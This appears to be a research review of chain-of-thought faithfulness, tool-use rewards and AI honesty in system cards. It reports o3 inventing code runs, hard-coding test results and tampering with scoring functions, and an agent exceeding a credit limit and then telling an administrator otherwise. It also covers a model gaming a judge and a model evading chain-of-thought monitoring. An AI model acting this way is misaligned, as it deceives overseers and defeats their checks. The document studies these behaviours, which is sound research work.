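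The cue comes either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both. It may be a plain summary of the user's views, or raw material such as emails or browser history from which the model has to infer them. Gema and colleagues then calculate three rates:

- The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of cued responses whose answer takes the side the cue favours.
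- The verbalized commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those cue-following answers whose chain of thought states an intention to tailor the answer.
- The unverbalized adoption rate is UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR), the share of all cued responses that follow the cue without stating that intention.

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the intention, UAR is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. To count as stating the intention, the chain of thought has to connect the user's politics to the answer, not just mention them.

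On all 15 open models tested, from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, VCR was lower when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. UAR was higher for tool cues on every model, by 3 to 21 points. The models also stated their intention less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, even among cues they had rated about equally clear.

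I'm less sure how many of these answers the cue caused. The average CFR was between 43% and 58% across the four conditions, and was lowest for raw material returned by a tool. The cues favour each of two opposing sides equally often, so a model that ignored them could match them up to about half the time. Gema and colleagues include only cases in which the model didn't commit to a side without the cue, but this doesn't show which side it would have chosen if it had committed. Some of the tool-channel answers may therefore match the cue by coincidence, in which case there was no influence for the chain of thought to mention. Young avoids most of this problem by counting only answers that changed after the hint.

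The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the judge model, but their order is less uncertain. A second judge model reproduced the main differences but gave higher VCR figures for every model. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which reuses FACE-Eval, instructs its judge to answer "not verbalised" when uncertain, so its rates may also understate how often models acknowledge a cue.

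Gema and colleagues tried to close the gap in UAR by instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because unacknowledged influence became more common for cues in the user's message.

They also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect from a transcript whether the answer had been tailored. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when it saw both the answer and the reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, but had no clearly detectable effect when the cue came from a tool. The reasoning helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, in both cases.

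In the tool conditions, the experimenters wrote the call themselves and placed it in the transcript with its result, and the model only continued from there. The falsified-output experiments suggest this matters, since models treated a number very differently when they had run the code that produced it.

A preference also differs from a computed result because a model may have reason not to mention that it's fitting an answer to someone's politics, whereas quoting an interpreter's 17 is good practice. For code, the opposite error is often more worrying, where the text credits a program with an answer that came from somewhere else. FACE-Eval can't detect that error because it only looks for influence that the text leaves out.

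## Training experiments that reward use of the tool's result

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the response read it from the interpreter or worked it out by hand and made a useless call. Trainers can try to separate the two cases by scoring the call as well as the answer. ATTC needs no training, and the preference training on GPT-4.1 changed only the prose around a fixed output, so neither experiment tests whether a different reward makes answers depend more on the tool. The most direct attempt so far used models that work with images.

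### Cropping the right part of a photograph

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about large images by writing Python that crops and enlarges them. In one example, the model has to identify the colour of some slippers on a boat. It crops a 200 by 100 pixel area from a 2,251 by 1,500 pixel photograph, receives the enlarged crop from the sandbox and answers "blue".

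They first examined two earlier models that also crop images, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. They counted the tool use as faithful if at least one crop did. On V*, a set of questions about small objects in high-resolution images, only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's passed this test.

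"Faithful" here means that the tool returned relevant evidence, which doesn't establish that the evidence produced the answer. The test is also lenient about what counts as relevant. In one printed transcript, the model has to decide whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman, and its first crop shows only her face and a wall. That crop would pass because the question mentions the woman, even though it doesn't show where the mailbox is.

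Hou and colleagues blame rewards that depend only on the answer or on whether the model called a tool. Their alternative, tool-aware policy optimization (TAPO), uses the reward

R = λ_acc · r_acc + λ_tool · r_tool

where r_acc scores the final answer, r_tool is the average score of the response's code steps, and the weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each step from the question and the tool's output, without seeing the code or the chain of thought. Its printed instructions award 1 to a crop that clearly contains an object from the question, 0.5 to a partial match and 0.25 to a crop that doesn't match.

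Suppose the answer has a weight of 1 and the tool score a weight of 0.5, and a response without a crop gets a tool score of 0. TAPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

| Response to the slippers question | Reward | Advantage under TAPO | Advantage with the answer reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops the slippers, answers "blue" | 1.5 | +0.72 | +0.5 |
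| Crops a patch of water, answers "blue" | 1.125 | +0.34 | +0.5 |
| Crops the slippers, answers "black" | 0.5 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
| Makes no crop, answers "black" | 0 | −0.78 | −0.5 |

TAPO rewards the relevant crop more than the irrelevant one, which an outcome reward cannot do. But a model that crops the slippers, ignores the result and guesses "blue" would also get +0.72. Although Hou and colleagues describe the rewards as step-wise, the method averages them into one score and gives every token in the response the same advantage, even when one crop is good and another is bad.

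The table below gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly, and the share it answered correctly with at least one relevant crop:

| Model | V*: correct | V*: with relevant crop | HRBench-4K: correct | HRBench-4K: with relevant crop | HRBench-8K: correct | HRBench-8K: with relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 73.1% | 24.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
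| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 70.1% | 20.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 76.8% | 1.0% | 71.2% | 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 76.1% | 33.5% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

CodeV's rate of faithful tool use is about 1.3 to 2 times that of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Thyme called visual tools in fewer than 10% of its runs, and often wrote as if it had cropped an image when it had not. On the very large images of HRBench-8K, even CodeV reached about four-fifths of its correct answers without a relevant crop.

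These models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Hou and colleagues trained versions of CodeV with different rewards from the same starting point. With an accuracy-only reward, the model drifted towards answering in text alone and averaged 67.5% on perception benchmarks, compared with 69.7% under TAPO. However, they compared these versions on accuracy and number of calls, not on faithful use. The training judge and GPT-4o also check for nearly the same thing, so CodeV's higher rate partly measures how well it learned what the judge rewards.

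### Damaging the crops

To test whether the models used their crops, Hou and colleagues damaged every tool output on V* in four ways. They masked the crop, replaced it with noise, swapped it for a random part of the photograph, or removed it. The ranges below cover all four:

| Model | Reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 17–40% | 3–18% | 1–4% |
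| DeepEyes | 3–6% | 0–0.5% | 5–6% |
| CodeV | 79–90% | 24–51% | 8–10% |

CodeV clearly reads its crops, since its reasoning nearly always changes when the crops do. Hou and colleagues conclude that it "genuinely relies on tool outputs", but the evidence for this is much weaker for its final answers. CodeV answered correctly with a relevant crop on 68% of the questions, yet ruining the crops changed at most 10% of its answers. The questions are multiple-choice, so a few answers that depended on a crop may have stayed the same by chance. More often, according to Hou and colleagues, the model switched to reasoning in text or answered directly. It still had the original photograph, which was enough for most questions.

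The lead over DeepEyes is also small in absolute terms. The smallest non-zero change in the results is 0.5%, which suggests that the test had about 200 questions and that the lead is roughly seven answers.

A model can detect that a crop full of noise is faulty, but the falsified interpreter outputs described earlier were plausible wrong numbers. An equivalent test for images would recolour the slippers in the crop and check whether the model answers "red". This might reveal more dependence than these four tests did.

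### From crops to numbers

The perturbation test is easy to apply to mathematics, because software can replace a number in the interpreter's output. TAPO's judge is harder to apply. A judge can see whether a crop contains slippers without knowing their colour, but to decide whether 17 is useful evidence in the distance problem, it has to solve the problem or have the answer. If it has the answer, it can look for 17 in the output, but a program consisting of `print(17)` would then pass, because TAPO's judge doesn't see the code.

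Showing the judge the code would help with that case, but the judge would then have to decide whether the program encodes the question correctly. Hou and colleagues tried having a judge assess the model's code and thoughts, and found this "both brittle and expensive". For tasks that don't require searching an image, which would include most mathematics, they keep the tool score near zero and penalise only obvious misuse, such as repeated crops that do nothing. CodeV scored 33.6% on the visual mathematics benchmark MathVision-mini, compared with 27.3% for the accuracy-only version. Because the tool score stays near zero on such tasks, this gain is weak evidence for rewarding relevant output in mathematics.

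### What mathematical systems have rewarded

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues observe that earlier research on code interpreters mainly aimed to improve benchmark performance. The rewards in these systems reflect that aim. *Tool-R1* (2025), which covers general tool use, adds rewards for the share of code blocks that parse and the share that run without errors. Code that only prints a number, such as `print(17)`, would therefore receive full marks on both.

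*VerlTool* (2025) trains a model for mathematics with a reward that includes a separate tool term. As printed, that term is 0 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one, whether or not the model used a tool. The total reward is therefore 1 or −1.25, which under GRPO gives the same advantages as 1 or −1.

In *AgentMath* (2025), a correct response with N > 0 code calls earns a bonus of

R_tool = min(R_max, 0.1 + 0.01N)

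This bonus rewards tool calls whether or not the model uses their results. A response that makes one call and takes its answer from the output gets a bonus of 0.11. A response that works out its answer without the tool but makes eleven useless calls gets 0.21, if the cap R_max allows it. A variant that gave the bonus for all answers averaged 61.4% on the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs, compared with 60.2% for training without a tool reward, a difference of less than one problem out of 60.

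Rewarding tool use only when the answer is correct has a drawback on hard questions. *FaithEyes* (2026), another system for images, compared a tool reward restricted to correct responses with one that scores calls independently of correctness. With the restricted reward, more calls failed and tool use eventually collapsed. If a model never solves a question, it gets no extra reward for working code, so training does nothing to stop its programs from deteriorating. Independent scoring prevents this, but it also lets a model get the tool reward on questions it answers wrong.

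In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) come closest to a process reward for tool use in mathematics, though with a calculator instead of Python. They convert written solutions into sequences of labelled actions, such as planning, calling the calculator and answering, and train small models to imitate them. They then use GRPO with a reward that combines the answer, the tool use, the form of the response and its similarity to the converted solution. The tool-use part checks whether the model makes a call when the converted solution needs one, whether each call is accompanied by a result, and whether that result matches the calculator's output.

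With Falcon-H1R-7B on GSM8K, removing the tool part of the reward lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 81.7% and the Tool Score from 0.76 to 0.51. The Tool Score measures the behavior that the tool part rewards, so a higher score with that part included is hardly surprising. The tool part doesn't depend on whether the final answer follows from the calculator's results, so a model could get the full tool reward and still answer from its own arithmetic.

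The accuracy gain is also hard to interpret. Before this training, the model scored 73.6% on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 73.3% on the far harder 2024 AIME. Its GSM8K score was therefore probably low because of how it wrote its answers or how the grader parsed them. Some of the later improvement may come from learning the required format.

### A bonus for calling the interpreter early

Lin and Xu wanted their model to explore with code instead of saving it for a last calculation. They first added a bonus to the reward of each correct response that contained code:

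Rᵢ = 1 + δ · clip((pᵢ − mean(p)) / std(p), −c, c)

where pᵢ is the position of the first call and δ is negative, so that earlier calls earn more. Training with this reward soon collapsed.

The trouble comes from GRPO's standardisation. If every response in a group is correct, the group would produce no update without the bonus, because subtracting the mean removes the 1 that each response earned for its answer. With the bonus, differences between the responses remain, and dividing by their standard deviation enlarges these differences to the size of an ordinary reward signal. Suppose four correct responses first call the interpreter at tokens 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. Unless clipping changes them, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether δ is −0.1 or −0.001. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1, so the update pushes harder against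 the correct response that waited until token 4,000 than against that wrong answer.

Lin and Xu's solution, advantage shaping policy optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage after standardisation:

Aᵢ = A_correct,i + clip(δ · (pᵢ − mean(p)) / mean(L), −k·A_correct,i, k·A_correct,i)

A_correct,i is the ordinary advantage based on correctness, L stands for the lengths of the correct responses with code, and k is below 1. In a group where every response is correct, A_correct is zero, so the clipping reduces the adjustment to zero. If the same four responses belong to a group of eight in which the other four are wrong, each correct response starts with an advantage of +1. With an average length of 8,000 tokens and the more cautious of Lin and Xu's settings, δ = −2 and k = 0.7, the four end up with about +1.38, +1.13, +0.88 and +0.63. Responses that call the tool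 earlier get a larger advantage, but no correct response gets a negative one.

Training with ASPO remained stable and produced the version described earlier, which called the interpreter sooner and more than twice as often, with no measurable change in accuracy. On the last problem of the 2025 AIME, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13, and a quarter of the responses contained more than 20.

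The extra calls may have been decorative, because the bonus depends only on where the first call occurs. Even a meaningless program at token 50 would earn it. Lin and Xu inspected many responses by hand and found no trivial code written to collect the bonus, and they note that accuracy and the share of programs that ran successfully held steady. But inspection can miss a decorative call, because a model can write a program for a result it is about to derive anyway, and that program would look reasonable to an inspector.

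A falsification test would separate these cases. The experimenter would take runs from the models trained with and without ASPO, stop each run after an interpreter output, and have the model finish it several times with the true output and several times with a plausible false one. If a call is decorative, the final answers should be distributed the same way in both sets. The true output also needs several completions because sampled answers vary even when the output stays the same. The experimenter should also record whether the model runs new code after a false output, since a model that recomputes the result in response to the error has used the output even if its final answer doesn't change.

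### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to the reasoning

Training may also affect faithfulness even when faithfulness isn't rewarded. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, studied this in models without tools. They count a chain of thought as faithful only if it contains enough information to determine the answer (sufficiency), it includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer (completeness), and changing it changes the answer (necessity).

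Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary math problems, then tested it on 1,000 problems to which they had added wrong hints. When the model followed a hint, its chain of thought acknowledged the hint less often as training went on. The reward had never involved hints, so this decline was a side effect of training.

Jia and colleagues changed the parameter update instead of the reward. In their most successful method, CoT Gradient, only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to that update. The model followed wrong hints about as often as before, but when it did, its chain of thought now reflected the hint at least implicitly around 90% of the time. In another experiment, models earned a reward for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests. They learned to hard-code the expected results, and about two-thirds of the hidden tests still failed. After ordinary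 training, models almost never mentioned the hard-coding in their reasoning. CoT Gradient made them mention it much more often but didn't stop them from doing it.

For tool-integrated reasoning, a similar method could weaken the routes from the question and the prose to the answer during the update, while leaving the route through the interpreter's output intact. It shouldn't block the first two routes entirely, because in the train problem, for example, the model needs the question to turn 2.05 hours into a clock time.

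Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a less consistent pattern, also without tools. They planted hints and measured how well a second model, the monitor, could detect the hints' influence from the chain of thought. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag, so 80% and 75% give 0.6. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, but by step 800 it had fallen 0.04 below that peak. The 0.11 gain comes from the best checkpoint, so chance may have inflated it. Training on a mixture of subjects that included instruction-following tasks produced larger and longer-lasting gains.

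The gains came with an increase in the answer's attention to the prompt, not to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well on this measure while its reasoning is a rationalisation.

In the study by Xiong and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.41 on mathematics after training on problems of medium difficulty, but only 0.06 after training on hard ones. They attribute the low score to how rarely the model solved hard problems, which gave reinforcement learning few successes to learn from. Yet Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose very hard problems so that their model would need its interpreter. That choice might make answers depend more on code but also make the written reasoning less informative. An interpreter might prevent this trade-off by making correct answers more common, but neither study tested this.

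### How a model can game the judge

A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to raise a judge's score without doing what its trainers want. TAPO is open to this in several ways. In one printed transcript, the model is asked where a person is standing in relation to a recycling bin, and it ends by "cropping" a region of 7,000 by 4,000 pixels from an image of 7,680 by 4,992. The crop keeps 73% of the picture, including both the person and the bin. Hou and colleagues present the response as unfaithful, but a judge that only checks whether the crop shows both objects could give it full marks.

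To guard against such crops, they include small, precise ones in the warm-up examples. They also say they instructed the judge to consider the main content of each crop, although the printed prompt doesn't mention size. The warm-up turned out to be essential. Without it, the model "either hacks the tool reward when it is easy to obtain" or stops writing code once penalties are introduced.

Averaging the step scores discourages risky crops. A model that misses with its first crop and succeeds with its second gets (0.25 + 1)/2, or about 0.63, while one that makes a single safe crop gets 1. In mathematics, the same kind of average would discourage exploratory programs and second checks, which are among the best uses of an interpreter.

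If the judge could read the chain of thought, it could assess whether the model used the tool's output, but the model could also influence the verdict. It could learn to write "the code confirms 17" after every call, even when it ignored the output. Xiong and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training a model against a monitor made its reasoning harder to monitor.

Trainers could reward dependence on the tool's output directly, without a judge, by falsifying an output during training and rewarding the model if its answer changed to match. But this would teach the model to accept false results, which is the failure measured in the experiments with corrupted code executors. In the distance problem, a model that received 23, checked the point (4, −1) and correctly answered 17 would get no reward.

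Falsification is safer as a test that the reward never includes, which is how Hou and colleagues used their damaged crops.

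## What has been observed in released reasoning models

Outside researchers can replace an interpreter's output with a false one only if they run the interpreter themselves. With some commercial models, they can run it by connecting their own tools, as in the experiments on GPT-5.4-mini. When the developer runs the interpreter, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, outside researchers have to rely on what the product shows them.

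### What outsiders can see

Everyone can read the final answer, and some products also show the code and its output. They rarely show the raw chain of thought, and often summarize it instead.

The missing part matters because the model runs code in the middle of it. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report from April 2025, describes models that "use tools in their chains of thought", for example by running Python to analyse data while they think. A user who can see the program and its output may still not see the sentences before and after them. In the distance problem, those sentences were where the model rejected the interpreter's 17 and kept its own 18.

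The same card reports that a summarizer for the chain of thought scored 0.95 on a test for disallowed content. That score measures whether the summaries are safe to show, not whether they accurately describe the reasoning.

Outside evaluators sometimes get more access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. Apollo had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared some of its results with those from the older GPT-5.5.

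### Code runs that never happened

Claiming to have run code when no run took place is the easiest of the four failures to prove, and the best-known examples come from o3. Before OpenAI released the model in April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a version that had no code tool and found that it often claimed to have run code. Transluce's report, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, draws on more than 1,000 conversations, many of them with an automated agent that tried to elicit false claims.

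In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. The model gave a long number and claimed to have checked it with a program, but the number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying mistake. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. These claims are false even without a log to check, because o3 has no laptop.

The figure of 71 in 1,000, about 7%, doesn't measure how often o3 invents code runs in ordinary use. Transluce was looking for false claims, and o3 had no code tool. Both raise the figure, since in ChatGPT o3 can run Python and has less reason to invent a run. However, the figure leaves out other kinds of invented runs, which lowers it.

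Transluce proposed several causes, some of which apply to language models in general. Models make up plausible facts, go along with what a user seems to assume, and learn to exploit weaknesses in a reward. A model may also behave differently when it lacks a tool it had during training.

Two further causes are more specific to reasoning models. An outcome reward gives full credit for a lucky guess with an invented justification, and none for admitting that the problem is too hard. The software also discards the model's chain of thought before the user's next message. If the user asks where a number came from, the model can no longer read the reasoning that produced it and may invent an explanation.

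Transluce also found that o-series models were more likely than OpenAI's GPT models of the time to falsely claim they had used a code tool. This fits both of the more specific explanations, but the two groups of models differ in many other ways. No one has isolated any of the proposed causes in o3 by changing one condition at a time, so they all remain hypotheses.

Discarded reasoning can't explain why a model invents a code run in its first reply, because the software hasn't discarded anything yet. The missing tool is a more plausible cause there, since the student model that Cheng and colleagues trained only with tools also made up outputs when it had no interpreter. For later replies, OpenAI could test the effect of discarded reasoning by replaying the same conversations with the earlier reasoning left in place.

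### What OpenAI measured in 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken. To reduce this, OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning version on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle it couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool the task required, made the tool return error codes, or left out something essential, such as the image a question was about.

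OpenAI then tested the model on similar tasks. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what it had done:

| Test, August 2025 | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing task with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These improvements are large, but the tests closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline to answer as posed, the share the model correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. Its honesty may therefore have improved less in situations unlike those OpenAI trained it for.

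All these tests put the model in a situation where it was likely to deceive. To estimate how often models deceived people in practice, OpenAI used a monitor to check the chains of thought in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate labelled set, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If both rates also held in real use, the false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true rates of deception would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. But false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when deception is rarer, so the true rates may be lower.

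The flags cover many kinds of deception. The only category that became more common in GPT-5 was failing to cite sources when instructed to, and in many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite. The drop in flags is unlikely to mean that the model's reasoning became less revealing, because in tests that OpenAI added to the card in 2026, GPT-5's chain of thought was on average more useful to a monitor than o3's.

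### What the newer cards report

Later models did not improve steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that, on prompts representative of ChatGPT use, GPT-5.5 had higher rates of deception than GPT-5.4 Thinking in some categories and lower rates in others. "Fabricated facts" seemed to increase, though OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details produced false positives.

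OpenAI also had both models write new continuations of its own staff's coding sessions. GPT-5.5 was more likely to act as though existing work was its own. A model that does this may take credit for a test or calculation that someone else ran, and the full session log would correctly show the run. Nearly all the problems in this experiment were minor, and the rate of serious ones was 0.01% for both models.

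The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes two tests that measure tool honesty more directly. In one, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. When OpenAI instead gave Astra time budgets ranging from four minutes to a simulated year, it failed 2.5% to 3.3% of the time.

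The 77.8% doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is less honest than GPT-5, which scored 11% with broken browsing tools in August 2025. A model fails the 2026 test if it answers from memory without saying so, even if it never claims to have searched. This is less serious than inventing a search, but it can mislead a reader who assumes that the model searched. OpenAI also ran the 2026 test without the standard instructions its products use to prevent this behaviour, so the rate in ChatGPT was probably lower.

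The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The card's original text gives Sol's failure rate as ten times Astra's, but 77.8% is almost 49 times 1.6%. OpenAI slightly changed the test later that month, which may account for the difference. Astra's rate is so low that a small change in it greatly affects the ratio. If Sol failed 77.8% of the time in both versions, a drop of about six percentage points in Astra's rate would produce the change.

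The other test covers coding tasks and counts false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or ongoing background work. It is the closest to Transluce's study because it would count a model's claim to have run code that it never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's rate of false reports was four times Astra's. OpenAI chose tasks likely to elicit dishonesty, so these rates don't estimate how often either model makes false reports in ordinary coding.

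The card's best evidence on ordinary work comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had both models write a new final turn, with another language model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor flagged minor problems, such as overstated confidence and false claims of success, in 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of Sol's. These flags also cover behaviour unrelated to tool results, so the percentages don't measure how often either model invented a code run.

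OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this experiment by reading the chain of thought, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be due to misbehaviour going undetected. OpenAI could check for this by comparing each final message with the record of tool calls, which would catch a false report of a run regardless of what the reasoning contained.

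All these figures are OpenAI's own, so they don't show how other developers' models behave. OpenAI also chose the tasks, the monitors and which results to publish, though its card includes some that reflect badly on Astra, such as more frequent flags for searching for credentials.

Astra may also be more honest because it recognises the tests. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Because of that awareness and the short testing period, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it measured as substantial evidence about the model. A broken search tool is an obvious thing to test, and a model that detects a possible test may be more likely to mention that the tool is broken.

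### What an execution log can settle

A complete log of tool calls would settle the dispute over the prime number, because if the log contains no program, the model didn't run one. A log can also show that a model misreported something it did. In one of Apollo's tests, described in the o3 card, an agent had 100 computing credits and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original allowance, but the log would contain the change.

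But a genuine run can return a misleading result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked o3 to speed up a piece of graphics-chip code. In 5 of 24 experiments, the model successfully tampered with the scoring function, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a very short runtime. A log would correctly show that the program ran and what time it recorded, so a reader would have to examine the program to find out that the code wasn't that fast.

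It is harder to establish why a model made a call. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The label suggests that the calculator ran, and its result may well have been correct. A log would show an ordinary calculation, with no sign that the model ran it to avoid citing a source.

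The raw chain of thought can sometimes show why a model acted as it did when a log of its actions doesn't. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A log would show the replies and what Astra did next, but the raw reasoning showed that Astra had sometimes recognised the replies as automated. OpenAI similarly says that monitors that see only a model's actions can detect highly destructive behaviour, but often can't distinguish a deliberate failure from an honest mistake.

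Even the raw reasoning doesn't establish what the answer depended on. The GPT-5.5 card describes a test with medical questions, some of which include the patient's own diagnosis. The model's reasoning treated that diagnosis with caution, often raising the possibility that it was a trap, and didn't visibly cite it as evidence. A monitor that read the reasoning therefore reasonably classified the diagnosis as unused. Across many responses, however, the model was more likely to choose the patient's diagnosis when the question included it. OpenAI attributes the monitor's mistake to lower faithfulness in the model, which resembles the result of the cue tests on open models.

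The monitor also made the opposite mistake. In a related test, the model considered the correct answer but chose another, and the monitor wrongly concluded that the model had used the evidence for the correct one. An auditor of code transcripts could make the same error if a model discusses an interpreter's output at length but answers from its own calculation. The falsification test from the previous section would help show whether the answer depended on the output.

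### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's chain of thought about as easy to monitor as those of earlier GPT-5 models. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

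To measure how well a model can control its chain of thought, OpenAI gives it a problem with an instruction about the form of its reasoning, such as alternating between capital and small letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk, wrote nothing related to the answer, and then answered correctly.

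That question only required recalling a fact, but Astra can also do much more than earlier models without written reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Its calls to the interpreter may therefore be redundant even when the transcript contains no earlier calculation.
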